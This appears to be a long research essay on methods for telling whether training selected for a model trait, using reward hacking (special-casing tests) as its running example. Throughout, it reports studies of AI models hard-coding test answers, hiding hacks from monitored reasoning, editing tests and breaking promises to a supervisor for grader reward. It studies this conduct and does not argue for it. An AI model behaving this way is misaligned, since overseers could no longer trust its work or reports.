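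Models can also differ in how many heads they use for a task. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested ten runs of one language model that differed only in their seeds and performed a task about equally well. They replaced the output of selected heads with the output from a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer switched to fit that prompt. In some runs, replacing one head's output switched the answer this way at least 90% of the time. Other runs required replacing the outputs of two heads, or at least three. In one comparison, a model with 99% accuracy relied on one head, and a model with 97% accuracy needed five. Relabeling the heads wouldn't change how many are needed, so the models work differently.

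Even so, the number of heads depends on the 90% threshold. If one head switches the answer 91% of the time in one model and 89% in another, the first model has a one-head circuit and the second needs at least two heads, even though the models may be nearly identical. He and colleagues found that when a claim was close to the threshold, simple estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported it 38% of the time. Some reported differences between seeds could therefore come from using too few prompts.

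Comparing raw weights would exaggerate the differences between seeds. In a small two-layer model, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found two heads that had almost no effect on the output. Their weights varied greatly between seeds, presumably because training didn't push them toward particular values. These two heads accounted for much of the difference between the models' weights but almost none of the difference in behavior.

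Earlier studies of individual neurons and simple algorithms found mixed results. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models from five seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic-like operations and found that the networks' circuits all came from one mathematical family, but the seed affected which members of the family each network used. Another 2023 paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that small changes in settings or initial weights could lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same kind of addition. In later studies of language models, too, the general type of solution tended to recur more often than its details.

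### Retraining the measuring tool

Some tools for examining a model's internals also depend on a seed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's internal activity. It learns a long list of features, such as "this text is about cooking", and represents the activity at each moment as a combination of a few of them. If researchers retrain the autoencoder from a new seed, the list may change even though the model is the same.

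The share of features that recur under a new seed depends on the length of the feature list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features had a match under a new seed when the list had 512 features, 87% when it had 4,096, and 55% when it had 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93% matched on average in a list of 15, and contrasted this with the roughly 30% that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose had reported for large autoencoders.

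A feature with no match in another seed can still be meaningful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that rarely recur individually often belong to groups that recur as a whole. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using no directions in common, if one measures positions north and east and the other measures them northeast and southeast. The paper also found that the features that did recur individually carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity.

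A researcher who wants to know whether a feature recurs across models first has to measure how much the tool's results vary on a single model. Suppose two autoencoders trained on one checkpoint share 55% of their features, and two autoencoders trained on checkpoints from different seeds share 50%. Most of the mismatch between seeds would have occurred with a single model, so it doesn't show that half of what the models learned depends on the seed.

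### How the description changes the count

Whether a property recurs depends on how someone describes it. Suppose a developer trains the coding model from five seeds and counts how many of the final checkpoints fit each of these descriptions:

| Description of P | Runs with P | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Special-cases on more than 5% of tasks | 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| Special-cases mainly by copying values from the test file | 3 of 5 | 0.19 |
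| Does so with one main head, in layer 12 | 1 of 5 | 0.01 |

Each description adds a detail to the one above it, so it can't be true of more seeds than that one is. Almost any property recurs if it is described vaguely enough, since nearly every seed gives a model that "does something to pass tests". Adding enough detail turns any property into an accident of the seed, because no other seed would produce exactly the same weights.

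The description should match the claim. The count in the top row is relevant to the claim that training selected for special-casing, even though the models use different heads. But if someone claims that training selected for a particular circuit, five models that behave alike don't count as five examples of that circuit. The developer also has to choose the description before examining the new seeds. Otherwise, it is easy to adjust the description until every run fits it or none does.

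A filter that checks the model's programs for lookup tables could work on all five checkpoints, but a monitor that reads the activity of one head in layer 12 would work on only one. The developer would have to find the right heads again after every new training run.

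## Telling selection apart from shared bias

If models trained from five seeds all special-case their tests, the developer can rule out the choice of seed as the cause, but can't conclude that training selected for the habit. Besides a reward that favored lookup tables, the five runs shared an architecture, an optimizer, pretraining text and a list of tasks, any of which could have produced the habit in all five models.

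Seeing the same habit across seeds is strong evidence against a seed accident, but it does little to show whether the reward or the pretraining text caused the habit. Suppose a habit would appear in roughly 5% of runs if it were a seed accident, and in 95% if either the reward or the pretraining text caused it. If five runs all produce special-casing models, that result is 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, times as likely if the reward is responsible as if the seed is. But it is equally likely whether the reward or the pretraining text is responsible, and that would still be true after another hundred seeds.

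Variation between seeds is weak evidence against selection, too. A hack may earn full marks and still be so hard to find that most runs never try it. So a property can recur or vary, and can depend on its benefit or not, in any combination. The counts in this table are invented, and each is out of 100 seeds:

| | Depends on P's benefit | Does not depend on P's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs across seeds** | Lookup tables that pass weak tests: 95 seeds, or 5 if the tables stop paying | A stock comment attached to every lookup table, which the scoring program ignores: 95 seeds, with no benefit to remove |
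| **Varies across seeds** | A hack that earns full marks but that few runs ever try: 30 seeds, or 0 if it stops paying | Head 3, out of eight interchangeable heads, being the one that reads the test file: about 12 seeds, whatever the reward |

Training with new seeds shows which row a property belongs in, but finding its column requires changing the training recipe. The columns are two ends of a scale, and a property can fall between them. Suppose a habit appears in 95 of 100 seeds, and still appears in 90 when it no longer increases reward. By the bounds given earlier, only 5% to 11% of the models that have the habit would have lacked it without that benefit. The rare hack in the table is much less common, but all 30 models that have it would have lacked it without the reward.

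Runs can also appear to differ because some are slower than others. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra describes text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters when her coauthors trained them from different seeds. She worried that one cluster might be an earlier stage of the other. The group looked at several checkpoints and found that the models at the center of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some other models moved to the better cluster. If three of five coding models special-case, the other two may start doing so with more training.

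### By-products

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues explained too many traits by their usefulness. They illustrated the mistake with St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where the domes rest on rounded arches. Two arches that meet at a right angle leave a tapering triangular space between them, called a spandrel. Spandrels are unavoidable when a dome rests on arches, but the mosaics in these ones fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches to make room for them.

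Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that researchers who study only finished networks may mistake this kind of side effect for something crucial. The human chin may be a similar side effect of evolution, which biologists call a spandrel.

Experiments, like observation, can make a by-product look as if training selected for it. If the developer stops rewarding lookup tables, the stock comment nearly disappears along with them, falling from 95 seeds to 5, even though only the tables ever had a benefit. Deleting just the comment, as in the earlier Price equation example, is a better test.

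A habit can grow even when every training example lacks it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used a prompt that encouraged GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to hack coding problems. It sampled ten answers per problem and discarded those that special-cased the tests, which left 146 honest answers. It then trained several models on these answers without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more after this training than before, although the training had rewarded it only for imitating honest solutions.

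The likely cause is the written reasoning that came with the answers. Half of it mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. Training strengthened this way of thinking about problems, and special-casing seems to have increased as a result. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the answers, so it probably isn't due only to subtle traces that a model picks up from its own writing.

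GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after this training, but still more than after standard training, which kept the encouraging prompt in place. One reader suggested training on the answers alone, or on rewritten reasoning, and asked how many seeds the researchers had used. The researchers agreed that both experiments would be valuable. If the reasoning is responsible, hacking should rise much less when models are trained on the answers alone.

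This is fairly good evidence that a model can acquire a habit even if training doesn't score the habit well. But the evidence comes from supervised training on a small dataset. In reinforcement learning with weak tests, special-casing would earn reward directly, and a by-product effect could add to that.

### Leftovers

Other traits are left over from earlier in training, and Saphra compares them to the human tailbone. Language models first predict words much as a table of common phrases would and pick up grammar later, so a component could form in the first period and stop being useful in the second. She told Quanta Magazine that the image classifiers' class-specific neurons might be vestigial.

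Removing a trait that no longer helps a network may still lower its score. Chen and colleagues describe such a trait becoming entangled with other parts of the network, some of which produce information that others cancel out. Switching off one part upsets this balance, so the score drops even if the network would have done just as well without the trait.

When a model is trained in stages, a habit left over from an earlier stage may have been useful in that stage. A model that assigns high probability to the hard-coded values in public code predicts that code better, so pretraining could have selected for copying values out of test files even if reinforcement learning didn't encourage it. Calling the habit a leftover rules out selection only in the later stage.

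Testing a model before the later stage begins can miss a property left over from earlier training, as an experiment on cognitive biases shows. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 biases in language models, including the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" sounds better than one with a "10% mortality rate". It scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version meant to trigger the bias.

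Two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, developed opposite biases after fine-tuning on instructions. On a measure of one such bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Anyone who tested only the pretrained models would have attributed the biases to the instruction data.

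Itzhak and colleagues first repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds per model. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. The three-seed averages correlated with the original fine-tuned models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so averaging recovered part of the original pattern but far from all of it.

They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on both its own instructions and the other model's, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. The resulting models mostly resembled those with the same pretraining. If the instructions had caused the biases, models with the same instructions should have resembled each other instead. On the two biases chosen because they ran in opposite directions in the two original models, most OLMo-based models kept negative scores and most T5-based models kept positive ones, whichever instructions they got.

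The models did group by pretraining, but only loosely. When Itzhak and colleagues sorted them by pretraining, the average distance between groups was 12% larger than the average distance within them, compared with 4% when sorted by instruction data. They fine-tuned the models by training a small set of added weights, which might have limited how much the instruction data could change the models. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because six conventionally fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

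The swap shows that something about the model before fine-tuning matters more than the choice between these two sets of instructions. That could be architecture or size as well as pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. The swap is not evidence that training selected for the biases at any stage, because no condition changed whether a biased answer improved the objective. Pretraining may have favored the framing effect because people's writing displays it and a model that reproduces it predicts their words better. Or the effect may be a by-product of something else that helps prediction.

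### Solutions that are simply common

Sometimes a property recurs across seeds because most of the solutions that training could reach have it. Imagine a model with three switches that start on or off at random and never affect the score. The model writes lookup tables if at least one switch is on. Seven of the eight settings have a switch on, so 87.5% of seeds produce a model that writes lookup tables, even though training didn't select for this. In a batch of five models, the chance that all five write lookup tables is about one half.

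Real networks also have far more weight settings that produce some behaviors than others. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent trained a classifier to compute a particular function with the probability that randomly drawn weights would produce that function, given that they fit the training data. The two probabilities were closely correlated. On this view, training often finds simple functions because they take up so much of the space of possible weights.

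A bias in the initial weights can explain a finished model only if it survives training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested when this happens. They trained small image classifiers whose random initial weights were scaled up or down by a chosen factor, with ten seeds per setting. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, classifiers at every factor learned over 99.5% of the training images, but average accuracy on new images was 85.0% with the smallest initial weights and 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap.

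Poor accuracy on new images therefore recurred even though it had no benefit. A new seed changes the initial weights but not their overall size, so comparing seeds would never have revealed the cause.

Other training methods reduced or removed the gap. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, reduced it to about 4 points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent, with larger steps, weight decay and altered training images, removed it and reached 94.2%.

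The earlier example of two weights whose product should be 3 shows that the training recipe affects whether the final weights depend on the starting point. When gradient steps are very small, a² − b² hardly changes during training. A run that starts at a = 2, b = 0.5 has a difference of 3.75 and keeps it until it stops near a = 2.33, b = 1.29. Adding a little weight decay shrinks the difference toward zero, so if training continues long enough, any run that starts with positive weights ends close to a = b = 1.73.

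Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple solutions that matters in practice comes from the whole training process, not just the architecture and initial weights. This seems right for their classifiers, but it doesn't refute Mingard's result. Das and colleagues varied only the size of the initial weights, and training could remove the effect of that size and still arrive more often at functions that many weight settings produce. They also didn't test language models.

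Weight decay makes selection harder to distinguish from inductive bias. If the developer adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, small weights improve the objective, so training selects for them. A trait that needs only small weights is then a by-product of that selection. If the optimizer instead shrinks the weights in a separate step, the same trait might count as a product of inductive bias. A claim about selection should therefore specify whether the objective includes such a penalty.

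### Blocking an attention pattern

Researchers can also interfere with the trait during training. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In runs without interference, using three seeds, this pattern appeared suddenly at about the same point in training. Soon afterward, the models got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

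Finding the pattern in every run doesn't show that it helps. Chen and colleagues even found that, across seeds, models with more of the pattern were no better at the language tasks. So they changed the loss. In one condition, attention between grammatically related words carried a penalty, which suppressed the pattern. In another, it lowered the loss, which encouraged the pattern. They trained three seeds in each condition and compared the models after 100,000 steps:

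| Condition | Loss on hidden words (lower is better) | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing the pattern clearly raised the loss, since the standard errors were only about 0.01. The evidence about grammar is weaker, because the drop of 7 points is about twice its standard error and, with three seeds, could be due to chance. The lack of a correlation across seeds probably means that every ordinary run already had enough of the pattern, so more of it made no difference.

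This is evidence that the pattern improved the objective during training, which supports selection for it in Sober's sense. It is better evidence than switching off heads in a trained model would provide, because the network could have learned another solution during training and still did worse. But the experiment doesn't test whether the pattern arises *because* it helps, since it removed the pattern without changing whether the pattern would be useful. To test that, researchers could train on text in which grammatical relations are useless for prediction, perhaps by shuffling the words, and check whether the pattern still forms. If it did, the architecture might be producing it regardless of its benefit.

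The penalty may also have suppressed more than the pattern. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty discouraged attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues compare its effect to making BERT treat a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. A useful control would penalize attention to words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated. If that raised the loss just as much, grammar would not explain the increase.

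Suppressing the pattern briefly and then allowing it gave the lowest loss. The improvement was small, it was no longer significant after longer training, and 3,000 steps was the best of several durations tried. Still, the result fits with how gradient descent works, since a step can strengthen a pattern that helps now even if learning something else first would lead to a better model. Selection for a trait doesn't mean the finished model is better for having developed it when it did.

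### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally produced an example in a small training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run didn't contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

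During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comes close to the severed condition for the property "keeps quiet about its hacks", because keeping quiet in the reasoning couldn't reduce the penalty. The result therefore suggests that training selected for this property, and it is more direct evidence of selection than the experiments on BERT or cognitive biases.

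However, each condition had only one run, so some of the difference could be due to the seed. Hiding the reasoning may also have changed how much reward the model got for hacking. A grader that reads about a planned hack is more likely to catch it, so hiding the reasoning could increase the reward for hacks the model plans openly, as well as removing the advantage of leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The comparison is also poor evidence about why the model hacks at all, since neither run was designed to stop hacks from being rewarded.

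### Changing one thing at a time

For the coding model, the developer could change the recipe in several ways and count how many seeds still produce special-casing. If only one explanation is true, it predicts a distinctive set of results:

| Why the model special-cases | Special-casing stops paying | Close reading of test files stops paying | Training starts from a model with no tendency to special-case | The optimizer changes |
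|---|---|---|---|---|
| It earns reward | Falls | Stays | Returns | Returns |
| It is a by-product of close reading | Stays | Falls | Returns | Returns |
| It is left over from pretraining | Stays | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
| Most solutions have it | Stays | Stays | Returns | May change |

Real results will be messier than the table, partly because several explanations can be true at once. Changes to the objective also often do more than their headings describe. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an experiment with a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning misleadingly described honest attempts to solve the problem. Someone who added this penalty only to keep training stable would also have changed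 how openly the models hacked.

A faulty detector can cause a similar problem. In the earlier severed condition, hard-coded attempts earn 0.4 instead of 1. If the detector misses one in ten of them, hard-coding earns 0.46 on average, so nine-tenths of its advantage is gone. But the missed attempts still earn 1, so training favors hard-coding that the detector can't recognize. Eventually the detector may find almost no hard-coding in a model that does it all the time. The developer should therefore also count hard-coded programs with a method that plays no part in training, such as having people read a sample of the model's programs.

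A sham change to training can help show whether side effects explain the result. Surgeons sometimes compare an operation with a sham that leaves out the step that is supposed to work. Similarly, the developer could train a third group of models with an equally large penalty on something irrelevant, such as long variable names. If special-casing falls just as much in that group, the disruption to training is a better explanation than the loss of the benefit.

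The developer can also remove the benefit in two ways that have opposite effects on the average reward. Giving hard-coded attempts a reward of 0.4 lowers the average. Giving every general solution a reward of 1, whether or not it passes, raises the average but leaves the model no incentive to improve its honest programs. If special-casing becomes equally rare either way, neither side effect is likely to be the cause. The developer can also test intermediate rewards, because a habit that depends on its benefit should usually become rarer as the benefit shrinks.

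A developer can test pretraining and reward together by combining a swap like Itzhak's with a change in the reward. The developer would start some runs from a model that tends to special-case and others from one that doesn't, and reward special-casing in half of each group. If runs from both models show the habit when it is rewarded, but only runs from the first show it when it isn't, then either pretraining or reward is enough to produce it. In that case, testing only the first model would wrongly suggest that reward doesn't matter.

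This design has four conditions, and each needs several seeds. Suppose all three runs in one condition have a property and none of the three in another do. If the difference in conditions had no effect, the three models with the property would all fall in the first condition 1 time in 20. With five runs in each condition, the figure is 1 in 252. With one run in each, it is 1 in 2, so the result means little unless the developer already knows how much runs of that recipe usually differ.

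## What a single run can show

A developer who can't afford several full runs under each recipe can still use the checkpoints saved throughout one run and the record of what the model trained on and when. The developer can restart training from a checkpoint, compare examples the model saw with similar ones it didn't, or track a property across checkpoints. These methods support some causal claims about the run, but they require assumptions that repeating the whole run would not.

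### Replaying from the middle

Biologists have restarted evolution partway through to find out when an outcome became likely. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Their food was a little glucose in a liquid that also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present (Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). The populations evolved much alike. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, and that typical pairs differed in fitness by only a few percent. But at about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate. It was still the only one after 30 years (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

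The long wait had two likely explanations. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that works only after certain others have occurred. Biologists call both situations "contingent", and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* warns about this double meaning.

In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether one rare mutation was enough to allow citrate use. They thawed frozen samples from different generations and let them evolve again. If one mutation were enough, old and recent samples should produce citrate users equally rarely. They found no citrate users among trillions of cells from the ancestor and the first 15,000 generations, while later samples produced them significantly more often. They concluded that some mutation had made citrate use more likely by generation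 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared.

That likelihood depends on the experimental conditions as well as the bacteria. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that when citrate is the only food, *E. coli* can evolve to use it within 12 to 100 generations through a similar kind of mutation.

Branching does the same with a model. The developer restarts training from a saved checkpoint with new random choices, and counts how many branches end with the property. (The checkpoint has to include the optimizer's internal state as well as the weights, or the restart itself disturbs training.) Suppose the coding model's reinforcement learning lasts 10,000 steps, and the finished model special-cases. The developer restarts it 20 times from each of four checkpoints with the reward unchanged, and another 20 times in the severed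 condition, where lookup tables no longer pay. The counts are invented:

| Restart from step | Branches with the habit, reward unchanged | Branches with the habit, severed condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The count jumps between steps 1,000 and 2,000 while the reward stays the same, so something during those steps committed this run to special-casing. The developer can search the record of those steps for events like the three lucky attempts in batch 212, and perhaps use them to build an actual-sequence explanation.

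The jump doesn't show that reward caused the habit. In every run that ends with a property, the share of branches that end with it has to rise at some point, because a branch from the last step always has the property. The share would climb from near zero to 20 of 20 even if the property came purely from the random seed. The share doesn't rise when averaged over possible runs. If 35% of branches from step 1,000 end with the habit, the checkpoints those branches reach at step 2,000 must have shares that average 35%. This run's share rose to about 95%, so the share must have fallen in many other continuations.

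Comparing the two columns shows the effect of reward. Nearly all branches started from step 2,000 end with the habit if it is rewarded, but only 4 do if it isn't, so the habit still needed further reward at that point. By step 5,000 it needs hardly any, so a developer who had saved only that checkpoint might wrongly conclude that reward never mattered.

A branch restarted from a checkpoint tests the effect of the training steps after that checkpoint, given everything before it. Testing the effect of earlier steps requires restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

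Branching can also take a lot of computation. This table would require as much as 128 complete runs of the reinforcement-learning stage. For a large model, a developer might be able to run only three branches from one well-chosen checkpoint, which can be enough to show a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

### When the outcome settles

New randomness can reveal little if it comes too late in training to change the result. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested when this point comes for image classifiers. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order. Then they blended the two networks' weights in varying proportions. If no blend had an error rate more than about 2 percentage points above the two networks' average, they counted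 both networks as having reached the same low-error region.

For every network except the smallest, some blends of copies that split at the very start were no better than random guessing. But copies of ResNet-20, a small classifier, reached the same region if they split after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or about 3% of training. Copies of ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on a larger set of images, did so if they split after 20% of training. Copies that split later also had less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. So Frankle's group repeated the test on two networks, giving every pair the full training time after the split, and the results barely changed.

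Kwok and colleagues' single nudges to their classifiers had much less effect if they came even 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large nudges, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, sent the copies to different regions. Reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's didn't put the two networks in the same region. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might have succeeded.

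A heavily pretrained language model isn't always very stable in later stages of training. Kwok's group fine-tuned BERT models that had gone through 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five language tasks, nudges separated the copies most when the model had the most pretraining. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when the group fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on math problems. A developer therefore can't assume that branches of the reinforcement-learning stage will give similar results just because pretraining was long.

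Two networks in the same low-error region can still answer individual examples differently. Special-casing affects a narrow set of situations, so the developer should count instances of it in each branch rather than infer it from how well the branches' weights blend.

### Random assignment within a run

A single training run of a language model includes a great many examples, so an experimenter can vary the examples instead of the runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten experiments at once while training a model with 1.5 billion weights, and changed only 1.8% of its data. In one experiment, they added benchmark questions and their answers to the data. By the end of training, this had inflated the model's scores by about 1 percentage point on questions it had seen 4 times and by 19 points on questions it had seen 144 times.

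Experiments like this measure what particular examples did in the run that actually happened. They assume that the experiments don't interfere, meaning that each outcome has the same probability distribution whether or not the other experiments take place. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk started from a checkpoint of an ordinary run, trained briefly on the data of one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no sign of interference among their experiments, though the check didn't suit one of the ten. The same method did detect interference between standard benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder version by 6.2 points.

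Interference is a serious problem if the property is special-casing. Suppose the developer gives a random half of the coding tasks weak tests and the other half sound tests, and the finished model special-cases on 60% of the tasks with weak tests and 55% of those with sound ones. The effect of the weak tests could be much larger than 5 points, because a habit the model learned on the tasks with weak tests could have spread to the rest. If every task had sound tests, the model might have special-cased on only 5% of them.

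The more general a habit is, the more this comparison understates the effect of its cause, so the design works much better for memorized facts than for motives. Bordt and Pawelczyk similarly recommend it for outcomes that depend strongly on small changes to the data, and advise care when two experiments target similar behaviors.

### Memorization in one model

Even if nobody planned an experiment, the order of the data can provide one. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure how much a model memorizes the text it trains on. A model gets better at predicting most text as training continues, so its improvement on a passage after training on it isn't all memorization. Their method subtracts the improvement on passages that the model never trained on. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

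memorization = (change on trained passages) − (change on held-out passages)

Both changes start from the checkpoint just before the model trains on the passages. Suppose that happens at step 5,000, and the average log-probabilities of the passages, where higher means better prediction, are as follows:

| | Just before step 5,000 | Step 6,000 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained passages | −120 | −109 | −101 |
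| Held-out passages | −118 | −112 | −100 |

By step 6,000, the trained passages have gained 11 and the held-out passages 6, so memorization is the difference, 5. The gains are in natural logarithms, so a typical trained passage is about e⁵, or 148, times as probable as it would otherwise have been. Comparing the two groups only at step 6,000 would give 3, which is too low because the trained passages were harder to begin with. By step 20,000 the gains are 19 and 18, so the model has lost most of what it memorized.

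The method assumes that the trained passages would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model hadn't trained on them. This would be false if, for example, later batches contained many more texts on the subjects of the trained passages than on those of the held-out ones. The method also assumes that a passage has no effect before the model trains on it, so a stray copy earlier in the training data could distort the estimate.

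Earlier researchers trained many models with and without a passage and averaged the results. Lesci and colleagues point out that this average describes a model architecture, while difference-in-differences describes one particular model. However, difference-in-differences gives only the average effect for a group of passages, because the counterfactual for a single passage is much harder to estimate.

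If a developer applied the same calculation to special-casing, using tasks instead of passages, it would measure only how much more the model special-cases on the tasks it trained on than on held-out tasks. The subtraction removes everything the two sets of tasks have in common, including any general habit of special-casing.

### Following a property across checkpoints

Checkpoints can show when a property appeared. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features inside two Pythia models through 32 checkpoints each. They trained a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder, on the activity of all 32 checkpoints together, so one list of features covers the whole run. The crosscoder also estimates how strong each feature is at each checkpoint.

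Some features existed in the random initial weights, weakened and recovered around step 128 of 143,000, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most features lasted a long time once formed. Features that respond to the previous word or word piece appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

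Timing can rule out some explanations. A circuit that forms at step 50,000 can't explain an improvement at step 10,000. If the coding model already special-cased before reinforcement learning began, reward didn't introduce the habit, though it may have strengthened it. But the order of events doesn't prove that one depended on another. Previous-word features would come before induction features if induction relied on them, but also if they were just easier to learn. (In this case, earlier research had found a real dependence.)

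A series of checkpoints is also misleading if the same measurement means different things at different checkpoints. A feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and Ge and colleagues found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000. A researcher who searched early checkpoints for a feature's final direction could miss an earlier form of the feature.

Step 1,000 also falls within the period when Pythia models from different seeds diverge, according to Fehlauer and colleagues, so the surrounding checkpoints are good places to try branching.

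### A rising trend in o3

The most relevant series of checkpoints for motives comes from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far four of these checkpoints acted on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is usually hard to see, because graders mostly reward what users want.

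They separated the two by fine-tuning copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy read the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model favors the grader by 40 points. (Højmark and colleagues mostly report log-odds, in which this gap is 1.7, because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move.)

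They made 36 such copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favor of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

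This is good evidence that the late checkpoint was more of a reward-seeker than the early one, at least on these tasks. The small changes in the other pairings make it unlikely that later checkpoints simply defer more to any authority they read about. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so are more likely to recall them. They judged that neither explained the rise. But on two of the four main sets of tasks, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

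It is weaker evidence that training *selected for* reward-seeking. All four checkpoints come from one run, which Højmark and colleagues list as a limitation. If each change between checkpoints were equally likely to be up or down, all three would be up one time in eight. Højmark and colleagues give a probability of 1.000 that the average gap grew, but that figure reflects measurement error in these checkpoints, not how often the gap would grow with another seed.

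Reward-seeking could also have grown as a by-product. A model that gets better at working out its situation will probably learn more about its graders, and might act on this knowledge even if doing so never raised its reward.

Researchers can test whether thinking about the grader raises a model's reward. Højmark and colleagues cite such a test by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. Unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. These results don't establish that the reasoning became more common because it raised reward.

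Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks with editable tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. This links reward-seeking to training that rewarded cheating, although it would be better to compare each cheating version with a copy trained for just as long with tests it couldn't edit.

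Branching could provide that comparison for o3. OpenAI could restart training from the early checkpoint several times and, in half of the branches, fix the tasks on which pleasing the grader earns more reward than doing what the user asked. If reward-seeking grew equally in both groups, the flawed tasks probably didn't cause it. If it grew only in the branches that kept the flawed tasks, that would be much stronger evidence of selection than the trend alone.

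### Which training examples raised it

Data attribution estimates how a model would differ if it had not trained on a particular example. Retraining without the example usually takes too much compute, so researchers approximate the answer from the existing run.

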